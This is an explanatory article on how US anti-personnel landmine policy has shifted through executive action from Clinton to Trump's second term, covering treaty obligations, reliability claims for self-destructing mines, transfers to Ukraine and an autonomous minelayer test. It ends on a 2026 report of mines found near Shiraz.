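# US landmine policy reversals and the fragility of restraint without a treaty

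## Mines, the Ottawa Treaty and US policy before 2014

The United States has never joined the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Since the 1990s it has limited its own mines mainly through executive policy, which a president or department head sets and a successor can cancel without a vote in Congress. Later administrations have tightened and loosened these rules several times. This history is a long test of unilateral restraint, in which a state limits its own weapons without a binding agreement that others do the same, and it is relevant to proposals to restrain autonomous weapons and AI in a similar way.

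### How the mines work

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. An anti-vehicle mine, which soldiers usually call an anti-tank mine, is triggered by a vehicle. A charge that a soldier fires by command is not an anti-personnel mine under this definition, because the soldier chooses the moment and the target. The best-known charge of this kind is the Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction.

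Armies lay mines to slow an attacker, steer him into their fire and guard their flanks. Most of the harm to civilians comes afterwards. A farmer's weight sets off a pressure fuze just as a soldier's does, and the fuze can keep working for decades. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), a report on the treaty of that name, put the typical active life of a long-duration mine at thirty years. Mined land keeps refugees from going home and farmers out of their fields. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported that mines were killing or maiming more than 20,000 civilians each year.

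Persistent mines stay live indefinitely. Non-persistent mines have two mechanisms to prevent this. The first is self-destruction, in which a timer blows up the mine, in US models after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The second is self-deactivation, which disables the mine if the timer fails. The mine needs a battery to fire, and the battery runs flat within 120 days. Part of the back-up's appeal is its simplicity, since a badly made battery only disables the mine sooner. The committee reported that US timers work 99.99 per cent of the time, and that one of the 32,000 mines tested self-destructed an hour late.

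The large wartime test of non-persistent mines came in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by Congress's audit office, counted 117,634 US mines used there, all non-persistent. Only 27,967 were anti-personnel, and the other 89,667 were anti-vehicle. Nearly all the mines came from Gator, a cluster bomb that scatters both kinds together.

At the reported reliability, about a dozen of those 117,634 mines should have outlasted their timers. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait afterwards reported a very large number of US duds, including both mines and cluster munitions. The US Department of Defense told GAO that the contractor's report contained inaccuracies, but supplied no figures to counter it. The report does not show how many mines could still have killed someone, since a dud may be a mine that never armed or one whose battery had died. Deminers still have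 to clear these duds and cannot assume that the batteries are dead.

GAO also examined what the mines had achieved. The Senate committee had written in 1998 that Gator successfully protected the flanks of US forces in the war. Four years later, the Pentagon could give GAO no evidence that the mines had killed or injured enemy troops, destroyed their vehicles or delayed their units. This is only weak evidence that the mines were useless, because records were patchy and a minefield that an enemy avoids leaves no wreckage, but it also gives little support for calling them indispensable. Some US commanders had been reluctant to use them on ground their own troops might have to cross.

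The only US use reported between that war and 2014 is a single anti-personnel mine in Afghanistan in 2002.

### One treaty bans, the other restricts

Each member of the Ottawa Treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stockpile within four years, except for a small number of mines kept for training deminers. It must also clear the mined areas it controls within ten years, though the other members can grant extensions. Article 19 rules out reservations, so no state can join while exempting itself from a clause. The ban covers self-destructing mines but not anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode when someone tampers with them.

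Amended Protocol II is the older and milder instrument. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons thought excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The text, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), allows anti-personnel mines on conditions:

- Every anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector a signal equal to that of at least 8 grams of iron.
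- Forces may lay persistent ones by hand only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that a fence or some other means closes to civilians. They must clear the mines before leaving, unless another state's forces take over the duty.
- Any anti-personnel mine that aircraft or artillery deliver must be non-persistent. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.
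- A state may not transfer anti-personnel mines to another state outside the protocol unless the recipient agrees to apply it.

The reliability standard covers only "activated" mines, so a mine that fails to arm on landing does not count as a failure. It is also far looser than the figures the United States reported for its own stock. Applied to the 27,967 anti-personnel mines of 1991, it would have allowed nearly 2,800 to remain live after a month and about 28 after four months.

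The protocol is the only treaty limiting anti-personnel mines that binds the United States. The Pentagon affirmed its obligations under it even in 2020, while loosening its landmine rules. Joining it required the military to give up almost nothing it wanted to keep. The executive branch repeatedly assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that US forces already followed the protocol's rules and that ratification would not reduce their effectiveness, and the committee called those assurances central to its decision to recommend ratification.

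### Four ways to hold a limit

A limit on weapons can sit at four levels of the US system, and they differ most in what it takes to remove them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Landmine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | In modern practice the president, by giving the notice the treaty requires; whether he may do so without Congress remains in dispute | Amended Protocol II |
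| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over his veto | Congress, by passing another statute; a temporary law also lapses unless Congress renews it | The 1992 export moratorium |
| Presidential directive | The president alone | The same president or any successor, by issuing a new one | The Clinton and Bush policies |
| Pentagon policy | The defence secretary | A later secretary, or the president | The policy of 2020 |

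The last two rows are executive policy. They are weak because they lack the Senate's consent, but for the same reason a president who cannot find 67 votes there can still use them to change what US forces do. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 briefing for lawmakers, records that the Senate committee attached a condition to its approval of Amended Protocol II to stop the president from putting the Ottawa Treaty into effect in practice without the Senate's consent.

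### From the export moratorium to the refusal at Oslo

Congress acted first, banning the export of anti-personnel mines for one year in October 1992 (section 1365 of Public Law 102-484). The following year it extended the ban for three more years, and according to the State Department (2003), a 2001 amendment extended it to October 2008. In the ten years before the ban, the government had approved only ten commercial export licences, worth $980,000 in total, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters valued the moratorium as a basis for American leadership on the issue, and its low cost probably helps explain why Congress kept renewing it.

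In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 1994, President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 he suspended US use of most types and promised to work for a worldwide ban, but reserved the right to use mines in Korea. Later that year the United States introduced a General Assembly resolution urging states to negotiate such a ban, and no state voted against it.

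Washington preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China and decided by consensus, so any member could block a text. Canada brought willing states together in a faster process outside the conference. The United States joined that process only for the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, and brought five demands. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, lists them as an exception for Korea, a waiver for American "mixed" mine systems, an optional nine-year delay, an opt-out clause and the right to sign with reservations. The other delegations rejected them. Clinton said, "There is a line that I simply cannot cross," referring to the safety of American troops.

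The US argument for a Korean exception rested on geography. North Korea kept a large army just above the demilitarised zone, much of it within 60 miles of Seoul and its ten million people. US plans relied on mines to slow a mass infantry attack until other weapons and reinforcements could stop it, and officials argued that without mines the North would probably destroy the city before the defenders turned the invasion back. American negotiators offered to limit the exception to cases where a United Nations Command had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant Korea. The states in Oslo wanted a treaty without exceptions, and they had some reason to fear that if they granted one country an exception for its hardest case, they would find it difficult to refuse the next country.

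An exception for Korea alone would not have brought the United States into the treaty. The Air Force's Gator bomb holds 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines by hand. Nobody can separate the two types once the bomb leaves the factory, so a ban on anti-personnel mines also rules out the anti-vehicle mines packed with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cited modelling in which a mixed minefield took nearly ten times as long to breach.

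Retired generals testified or wrote on both sides. The Pentagon estimated that banning mines without replacing them could raise US casualties by up to 30 per cent in a war in north-east Asia. James Hollingsworth, a retired lieutenant general who had commanded a corps in Korea, thought other methods could stop a North Korean advance. He warned that scattering mines south of the zone, in the path of refugees and of the defenders' own counter-attack, would be "a game plan for disaster". Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, went further, saying, "We kill more Americans with our mines than we do anybody else." Most officers did not share Gray's view, but GAO later found no record of the 1991 mines having any effect, which fits his view better than the Pentagon's.

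### A conditional promise and a law that never took effect

Instead of signing the treaty, Clinton set target dates for giving up anti-personnel mines. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Army Destroys Last Non-Essential Dumb Mines* (1998), the United States would seek to end its use of them outside Korea by 2003 and everywhere by 2006, and would sign the treaty in 2006 if the Pentagon had suitable alternatives by then. Human Rights Watch objected that nearly all the major US allies had already judged a search for alternatives unnecessary; every NATO ally except Turkey had signed. The condition was also flawed because it left the Pentagon, the department that most wanted to keep the mines, to develop their replacements.

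Congress had meanwhile tried a firmer measure in *Public Law 104-107* (1996), which forbade US forces to use anti-personnel mines for one year, starting on 12 February 1999, three years after enactment. Section 580 exempted command-fired Claymores, as well as marked and monitored minefields along international borders or in demilitarised zones. These exemptions would have covered fixed minefields inside the Korean demilitarised zone, but not mines scattered by aircraft or artillery south of it.

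The moratorium never took effect. In May 1998 Defence Secretary William Cohen and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton, asked the Senate Armed Services Committee for relief from it. They argued that no technical alternative was likely to reach the troops before 2003, and that replacing the mines in Korea alone would take an estimated 17,000 more soldiers. The law would also have barred the use of the mixed systems, which made up two-thirds of the military's scatterable anti-tank capability. Congress repealed the moratorium in that year's defence authorisation act, Public Law 105-261, four months before it was due to start. In his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) welcomed the repeal as the relief he had requested.

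A statute does not guarantee restraint either. This one ended because the president, the Pentagon and a majority in Congress all wanted it gone, and it had not yet constrained anybody. But because it was a statute, the administration had to ask publicly for it to end and win a vote. Any such law may also be limited in what it can do. In the same signing statement, Clinton wrote that several other provisions of the act might intrude on his powers as commander in chief, including his power to direct military operations, and that he would interpret them accordingly.

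### The Bush policy

George W. Bush's policy of 27 February 2004 committed the United States to stop using persistent mines of every kind by 2010 while continuing to develop self-destructing ones, according to a summary by the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank that favours keeping landmines. The policy dropped Clinton's aim of joining the Ottawa Treaty.

The Clinton policy had restricted mines according to their intended target, whereas Bush's restricted them according to how long they stayed live. Bush's policy was stricter than the Ottawa Treaty on anti-vehicle mines, because the treaty leaves persistent ones legal. It was much looser on anti-personnel mines, because US forces could use non-persistent ones anywhere and with no end date. Whether that was a better rule for civilians depends heavily on the reliability figures for non-persistent mines, and on whether those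 figures hold on a battlefield as well as on a test range.

The United States did not sign the Ottawa Treaty by 2006, the target year Clinton had set. Bush had been able to abandon that target without a vote, and Barack Obama could replace Bush's policy the same way. The Obama administration began a review of landmine policy in 2009 but did not produce a new policy until 2014.

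## The Obama, Trump and Biden policies, 2014 to 2023

Barack Obama limited US use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. None of them asked Congress for a vote. The table compares the three policies. A combatant commander is a four-star officer who runs US operations in a region such as Europe or the Pacific.

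| | Obama, 2014 | Trump, 2020 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where US forces may use the mines | Korean Peninsula only | Anywhere | Korean Peninsula only |
| Who approves use | The president | The combatant commander, who then notifies the defence secretary | Not specified in the White House fact sheet |
| Production | None | Non-persistent mines only | None, and no development |
| Transfer | No separate pledge; the export moratorium applied | Only as US law allows | None, except for mine detection, clearance or destruction |
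| Destruction of stocks | All mines not required to defend South Korea | Persistent mines left in inactive stocks | All mines not required to defend South Korea |
| Persistent mines | Use already ended | No use; a small number kept for training deminers | No separate rule; the limit on use covers both kinds |
| Joining the Ottawa Treaty | A goal, with no date | Goal dropped | A goal, with no date |

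US practice hardly changed despite these large changes in policy. The Pentagon acquired no anti-personnel mines under the 2020 policy, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, part of a regular survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. US forces used none in these years. Officials put the stockpile at about three million in both 2014 and 2022.

### Obama's announcements and the directive

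On 27 June 2014, at a conference of the Ottawa Treaty's members in Maputo, Mozambique, the US delegation announced that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, even to replace expiring ones, and that it was looking for ways to eventually join the treaty. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) described the rest of the policy as still under consideration. Bush's rules on use therefore stayed in force, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, and US forces could still lay non-persistent mines anywhere.

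The production ban had no immediate effect on output, because the United States had made no anti-personnel mines since 1997. Patrick Leahy, the senator behind the 1992 export moratorium, called it "incremental" but "significant", Just Security reported, since it made an informal practice official policy. Its main effect would come later, as the existing mines expired. Their batteries have a shelf life of 36 years, and a US official told Human Rights Watch that the government would not replace them. The Pentagon expected the stock to start declining in about ten years and to be useless ten years after that. If every later president had kept the ban, the United States would have run out of working anti-personnel mines by the mid-2030s without destroying any.

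On 23 September 2014, a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2014) committed the United States, outside the Korean Peninsula, not to use anti-personnel mines or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. It also committed the country to destroy any stocks not needed to defend South Korea. This Korean exception was less open-ended than it looked. According to the Arms Control Association, an official said the policy applied in Korea too, so the mines kept for Korea would have expired along with the rest.

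Obama put the policy into Presidential Policy Directive 37 (PPD-37) in January 2016, sixteen months after announcing it. The directive gave the Pentagon a formal text to follow, but it was still executive policy. It would have removed anti-personnel mines from the stockpile, but Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2017 to bar the Pentagon from destroying them until the department had completed a study of landmine policy, according to Bromund (2020) in *The Trump Administration Is Right to Correct U.S. Landmine Policy*, a Heritage Foundation report.

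Obama may have had a chance to make a firmer commitment by joining the Ottawa Treaty. In May 2010, 68 senators signed a letter supporting the treaty, one more than the 67 votes needed to approve it, though signing a letter commits a senator to much less than voting does. The administration was then only six months into its review, which took more than four further years. Republicans won control of the Senate a few weeks after the review finished.

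### How the 2020 policy was made

The 2020 policy began with a study that Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, ordered as part of his National Defense Strategy, which centred US planning on competition with other great powers. The study took about a year and weighed military, political, technological and diplomatic factors (Garamone, 2020, *Trump Administration Broadens Use of Landmines*). The Pentagon, which finished the work in 2018, said the study had found "a critical capability gap" caused by the existing restrictions.

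The Pentagon did not publicly explain what the gap was. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2021) suggested that incidents in Afghanistan in 2019 and at Manda Bay, Kenya, in 2020 might have prompted the rethink. That seems unlikely, since the study was finished before either incident. Vic Mercado, the acting assistant defence secretary who presented the policy, also said he saw no need for mines in Afghanistan. He talked about a war with Russia or China instead, but repeatedly declined to describe a specific situation in which mines would help, according to Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again*.

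On 31 January 2020 the White House announced that Trump had cancelled Obama's policy. The same day, Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, signed the replacement, a three-page memorandum titled *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). It removed the geographic limit, and under it planners were to assume that non-persistent mines would be available. It kept some restraints, requiring every mine, including those laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that would disable it, which is stricter than Amended Protocol II.

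The change moved two separate powers. One was control of landmine policy itself, which passed from the president to the defence secretary. In questions and answers published with Mercado's statement, *Landmine Policy*, the Pentagon said Trump had decided that landmine policy, "like policies for all other conventional (non-nuclear) weapons", was the secretary's responsibility. This makes administrative sense, but it assumes that mines should be treated like other conventional weapons. Supporters of the Ottawa Treaty want special rules for anti-personnel mines because they reject that assumption.

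The power to approve the use of mines also moved further down the chain of command. US policy had required presidential approval since 1996, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2020). Esper's memorandum let a combatant commander authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. On the day, Mercado told reporters that the secretary would have to approve any use outside Korea, but the signed memorandum contains no such requirement. Mercado also said, "I would say that war is exceptional," and on that reading the word "exceptional" does little to limit use.

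### Did the military need them?

General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called anti-personnel mines "an important tool in the arsenal" in March 2014. When the June announcement stopped only production, his office supported it, noting that it protected current capabilities while the military worked on a substitute. The September limits removed that capability outside Korea. Bromund wrote that Obama imposed them in defiance of Dempsey's advice. But Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel "fully supports" the change, his spokesman said in *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014).

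In his memorandum, Esper made the military case for mines in general terms, writing that they slow and steer an attacker and let a smaller force hold off a larger one. Mercado added that even the possibility of mines would make an enemy stop and consider whether to clear a field.

Human Rights Watch replied that the United States had fought many kinds of war since 1991 without relying on anti-personnel mines. This is good evidence that it did not need them in those wars, but weaker evidence about the kind of war the Pentagon had in mind in 2020, against a great power such as Russia or China, because US forces had not fought one in that time. The Independent reported that Rob Berschinski, who coordinated landmine policy on Obama's National Security Council staff, also disputed that the mines were especially useful.

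Bromund cited two studies of alternatives, by the US National Research Council and NATO, as finding that anti-personnel mines gave troops crucial tactical capabilities. In its reply to GAO, the Pentagon had recommended the council's 2001 study and others by the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, but warned that it might disagree with some of their policy recommendations. The detailed modelling that the Obama administration announced in June 2014, on how to manage the risks of losing the mines, was more relevant to its policy, but according to Bromund the government never announced any results. The public therefore could not check the analysis behind either the case that the United States could cope without mines or the 2018 finding that it could not.

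The United States had also spent about $2 billion over more than 20 years on systems that could replace the mines, by Human Rights Watch's count. One of them, the Spider, is a networked munition originally designed to detonate either on a soldier's command or on the victim's contact. The Pentagon later limited it to command detonation, which the Ottawa Treaty allows, and US forces have used it in combat. Its use in combat shows that troops can replace some mines laid close to their own positions, but not that they can replace Gator, which aircraft scatter far from any soldier with a firing switch. The Pentagon was still developing a remotely detonated successor to Gator in 2020.

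Leahy and the Pentagon also disagreed about whether American restraint influenced other countries. Leahy said that the 2020 decision "reverses the gains we have made and weakens our global leadership". Jonathan Hoffman, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told reporters that the earlier ban had had "no impact on the policies of our adversaries", according to The Washington Times (2020). Both could be right, since Russia and China had stayed outside the treaty throughout, while allies that had joined it, including France and Germany, objected to the 2020 policy.

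Bromund argued that factory-made anti-personnel mines now cause little of the harm. He cited Landmine Monitor's figures for 2018, when mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,897 people. Improvised devices caused 3,789 of these casualties, explosive remnants 1,410 and conventional mines only 332. These categories leave out 1,366 casualties, so 332 may be too low. The treaty also bans improvised devices that a victim sets off. Even so, most of the casualties in his figures came from weapons that a change in US policy would not directly affect.

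### The 6 in 1 million figure

In 2020 the Pentagon answered the humanitarian objection mainly by saying that a US mine had only a 6 in 1 million chance of "being active after a pre-determined period". At that rate, the 117,634 mines of 1991 would have left, on average, less than one live mine. Neither Mercado nor the Pentagon's questions and answers explained how the department derived the figure.

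Published test results are not enough to support a failure rate of 6 in a million. According to GAO, the Pentagon had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground by 2002 and reported that no live mines remained. When *n* tests produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which here is about 45 in a million. Showing that the rate is below 6 in a million this way would take about 500,000 tests without a failure.

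Combining the Pentagon's older claimed failure rates, 1 in 10,000 for the timer and under 1 in 100,000 for the battery back-up, does not produce the figure either. If the two fail independently, fewer than 1 mine in a billion should stay live. The closest match is the back-up's rate alone, which equals fewer than 10 failures in a million. If the figure came from that rate, it would overstate the risk, because a mine stays live only when both mechanisms fail. But this is a guess, and it assumes the Pentagon's failure rates are right.

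Critics pointed to Kuwait, where a contractor had counted 1,977 dud US mines in one of the country's seven sectors, although only a dozen or so were expected from the whole war. The Pentagon objected that 746 of these were one type of artillery-fired anti-tank mine, and that US forces had fired only 432 of that type. This is a real problem with the data, but excluding that type still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. A Pentagon project manager who visited the operation had also judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

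Even if accurate, the contractor's count of duds does not refute the Pentagon's figure of 6 in 1 million, which covers only live mines. In Gator tests, about 3 per cent of the anti-vehicle mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. If those rates held for all the mines used in 1991, roughly 4,000 would never have armed, more than enough to account for the duds the contractor found.

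Other evidence bears more directly on the safety mechanisms. Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2004) set Army manuals and test records against the government's assurances, and the conflict is plain in GAO's report:

- The Army's 1998 field manual put the share of scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct as intended at 2 to 5 per cent, which is 200 to 500 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.
- In a test of 564 mines from the Volcano system, which scatters them from a vehicle or helicopter, one was left as a hazardous dud. That is about 1,800 in a million, though its battery might have run down later.
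- Clearance workers in Kuwait described what they thought were Gator mines exploding untouched more than a year after the war, when their batteries should have been long dead. They suspected the desert heat.

The Pentagon had given GAO records of reliability problems in eight self-destructing systems by 2002. Even so, the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2004) reported "no failures of the self-destruct system" in more than 67,000 tests.

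The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States last produced these mines in 1997 and called their failure rates unpredictable. An old battery is more likely to disable a mine than leave it live, so age may reduce the number that stay live for long periods. It may also produce more duds, because a mine without power cannot self-destruct.

Human Rights Watch would have objected even if the self-destruct timers worked perfectly, because until a mine self-destructs, a civilian can set it off just as a soldier can, and it may explode by itself while someone is nearby. At a briefing two weeks after the announcement, Pentagon officials conceded that mines are indiscriminate but argued that all weapons are to some extent. With most weapons, however, a person chooses the target at the time of firing.

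### The 2020 policy under Biden

Biden had called Trump's landmine policy "reckless" during the campaign and promised to reverse it, but he did not do so on taking office. On 5 April 2021 Stan Brown, a State Department official, said that the administration had not yet discussed changing the policy and referred reporters to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon first defended the policy. On 6 April a spokesman, Mike Howard, emailed reporters that it "remains unchanged" and that mines were a vital tool the military "cannot responsibly forgo", as Roque reported in *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now*. Much of his statement repeated Mercado's from 2020 almost word for word. Later that day the press secretary, John Kirby, called Howard's reply accurate but said the department was analysing Esper's decision and would then know whether "further review" was warranted. The Washington Examiner's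 *Pentagon hints Biden administration may reverse Trump-era US landmine policy* (2021) described Kirby's statement as a clean-up. Two days later Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that Biden intended to roll the policy back and that a review had begun "to do just that".

The 2020 change probably contributed to the confusion. It gave the Pentagon responsibility for landmine policy, so Pentagon officials were defending their own department's rule, and they continued to do so until they were told otherwise.

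Another 14 months passed before the policy changed. Leahy and 20 other members of Congress wrote to Biden in June 2021 asking him to restore the 2014 rules as a first step, and 37 organisations asked in January 2022 for a ban without geographic exceptions. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. US officials were soon condemning Russia's use of anti-personnel mines while their own policy still allowed American forces to use some of these mines anywhere. Trump's policy lasted almost 29 months, about 12 under Trump and 17 under Biden. Biden could have cancelled it on his first day without a vote, so the delay came from within the executive branch.

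### The 2022 policy and NSM-17

The administration announced the new policy on 21 June 2022, in Washington and at a meeting of the treaty's members in Geneva. The policy restored Obama's limits and added explicit promises not to develop, export or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Brown contrasted the policy with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, according to Kimball and Gordaneer (2022) in *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. Asked when an alternative for Korea would be ready, he referred the question to the Pentagon.

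The Korean exception survived mainly because of American commitments to South Korea. The United States had no minefields of its own, and South Korea owns the mines in the demilitarised zone. But Brown argued that joining the treaty would stop the United States from meeting those commitments, because the treaty also forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to use mines. The two countries' command arrangements make this problem worse, because in a war an American general would command South Korean troops. The Stimson Center disagreed, arguing that mines under South Korean control did not prevent the United States from joining. The treaty's text supports Brown, at least while South Korea plans to use mines and an American would command its troops.

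The exception also left unclear how many mines the US had promised to destroy. Brown put the stockpile at about three million but did not specify how many were needed to defend South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). When asked, the Pentagon did not immediately say whether it would discard any, Defense News reported in *Most land mine use by US military banned except for Korea* (2022). The promise could have covered most of the stockpile or none of it, depending on how the Pentagon judged Korea's needs.

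National Security Memorandum 17 (NSM-17) formalised Biden's policy, covering both the limits on mines and the US programme that helps other countries clear them. It made landmine policy a presidential decision again, so a defence secretary could no longer change it alone. A later president still could, and a subsequent memorandum from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon is now called, records that NSM-17 was rescinded.

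The Pentagon issued its instructions for carrying out NSM-17 on 15 March 2023, almost nine months after the announcement. The senior Republicans on four congressional committees had been waiting since September for the Pentagon's implementing rules, including how a commander might obtain a waiver to use mines outside Korea, and for ten-year projections of the stockpile and of the cost of new mines. Congress received the administration's response on 23 March.

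## Transfers to Ukraine, the 2025 rescission and withdrawals from the treaty, 2024 to 2026

On 20 November 2024, twenty months after the Pentagon issued its instructions for NSM-17, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin confirmed that the United States would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. Biden's published policy ruled out such a transfer. On 2 December the administration included more of the mines in a $725 million weapons package.

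### The case for the transfers

Austin cited a change in Russian tactics. Armoured columns had led Russian attacks earlier in the war, and the United States was already supplying anti-vehicle mines to stop them. By late 2024 Russian infantry were advancing on foot to open the way for the vehicles, and anti-vehicle mines do little against infantry. Ukraine had asked for anti-personnel mines, and Austin added that it was already making its own, less safe ones. This argument was awkward because Ukraine, a member of the Ottawa Treaty since 2006, had promised not to make any.

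The United States sent only non-persistent mines. Officials said Ukraine had promised to use them on its own territory and to keep them out of populated areas. The mines probably added little long-term danger compared with the persistent mines Russia had already laid across the country, even if they fail far more often than the Pentagon's figure of 6 in 1 million. Their timers run for 15 days at most, so most farmers would return to the front-line fields long after the mines should have expired. Clearance teams would still have to deal with the duds.

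The transfers contradicted the 2022 policy, which made no exception for non-persistent mines. It allowed transfers only for detecting, clearing or destroying mines, and it ruled out helping anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty forbids. The Stimson Center concluded that Biden had violated his own policy. His officials defended the transfers by distinguishing non-persistent mines from persistent ones. Bush and Trump had based their policies on that distinction, but Biden had dropped it in 2022. The breach had no legal consequences, because a president can make an exception to his own executive policy at any time.

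The export moratorium was potentially a harder obstacle, because it is a statute. As Congress wrote it in 1992, it barred transfers of anti-personnel mines under the Arms Export Control Act and aid involving them under the Foreign Assistance Act. The December package came from US stocks under the Foreign Assistance Act. The administration could still have acted lawfully if the moratorium, which Congress had kept going by temporary extensions, had lapsed, or if Biden had used some power to waive it. It remains unclear whether the administration relied on either ground. The Stimson Center's account gives no legal basis for the transfers. Landmine Monitor (2025) described them as "seemingly reversing" the moratorium, while FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, considered them a plain breach of the export ban.

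The treaty forbids its members to acquire or use anti-personnel mines, so Ukraine broke it by accepting the American mines, even before laying any. The United States is not a member, so it did not break the treaty by sending them.

### Hegseth's memorandum of December 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 2 December his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a Department of War memorandum which recorded that the president had rescinded NSM-17. Hegseth himself cancelled the Pentagon's instructions of March 2023. He ordered a review that was to recommend a new policy within 90 days, and issued interim rules that took effect at once. He also listed what he expected the new policy to do:

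- destroy only those mines that are inoperable or unsafe;
- call for continued development of advanced systems for denying ground to an enemy;
- give combatant commanders a way to report gaps in such capabilities;
- set no geographic limits on planning for mines or using them;
- give combatant commanders the authority to use them.

Hegseth settled the main features of the 2025 policy before the review began, so the review had little left to decide. He gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to look for capability gaps. The Pentagon had finished a study before adopting the 2020 policy, and cited the "capability gap" it claimed to have found.

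Much of Hegseth's military argument, including the description of mines as a "force multiplier" against an enemy that may be "numerically superior", repeats the Department of Defense memorandum of 2020 word for word. He had far more evidence to draw on than was available in 2020, because Ukraine had since used tens of thousands of mines to slow the Russian army. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told the Washington Post that Hegseth had ignored radical changes in land warfare, and that the United States faced no threat against which mines were "on balance useful". The war in Ukraine is evidence against Kimball's first claim if he meant that mines no longer work. It is much weaker evidence against his second, because Ukraine is defending its own land against a larger neighbour and the United States seldom fights that kind of war.

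The interim rules restore those of 2020 almost unchanged. Combatant commanders again approve the use of mines, every mine must self-destruct within 30 days, and persistent mines remain off limits. Hegseth also told the armed services to consider systems that soldiers could switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it passes.

Under the interim rules, any limits on where and how US forces use mines will come from the rules of engagement for each operation. This gives commanders some flexibility to account for local conditions, since a mine suited to an empty mountain pass may well be wrong for a valley full of farms. But the armed forces usually keep rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a limit exists.

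The White House and the Pentagon announced the 2020 policy on the day Esper signed it. Hegseth's memorandum became public only on 19 December, when the Washington Post reported it in a story that the Daily Herald also ran, as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The story described the earlier limit on use as "domestic legislation", but it was executive policy, so Trump could remove it without asking Congress, and the public learned of the change 17 days after it was made.

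### The review, the demining programme and a driverless minelayer

The 90 days ran out on 2 March 2026, but no final policy appears to have followed by early December. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking the Pentagon what its policy was, and an FCNL guide still listed the December memorandum as current policy. The interim rules stay in force until Hegseth signs a replacement, so the delay does not disadvantage the Pentagon.

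The title of NSM-17 also named the US Humanitarian Mine Action Program, which pays for clearance abroad, so the Washington Post reported that Trump had rescinded the programme too. Hegseth did not write that it had been rescinded. He told the under secretary for policy to consult the State Department on the president's intentions for it, and wrote that the United States should remain "a global leader" in clearing unexploded ordnance.

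Demining had already lost US funding by then, for unrelated reasons. The administration froze US funding across the whole sector in 2025, a Landmine Monitor researcher told UN News (2025). The State Department also ended nearly 100 security assistance programmes or let them expire, including some for demining, according to a Century Foundation report cited by Common Dreams. Some groups evidently still received money, since *Trump's Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* (Letman, 2026) described how new conditions on American aid threatened demining groups' work that October.

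In May 2026, US Army soldiers at Camp Grayling in Michigan tested the Autonomous Volcano, a driverless truck carrying the Army's existing Volcano mine dispenser. They first fired it by remote control and then had it lay two minefields without human help, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*. A full load is 960 mines, enough to cover about 32 acres.

The truck drives and lays mines autonomously, but the mines themselves work as they always have. Volcano canisters come in two versions, one with six anti-vehicle mines and one with five anti-vehicle mines and one anti-personnel mine. A full load of the mixed version would contain 160 anti-personnel mines. The 2022 policy would have barred the Army from using that load in any war outside Korea, but not from building the truck or filling it with anti-vehicle mines.

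### Mines near Shiraz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 26 March, Iranian state media and Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist travelling with Iranian government escorts, posted images of small metal canisters scattered around Kafari, a village near the southern city of Shiraz. Bellingcat, a group that investigates public images, found that at least three of the canisters were about two kilometres from the entrance to an underground missile base.

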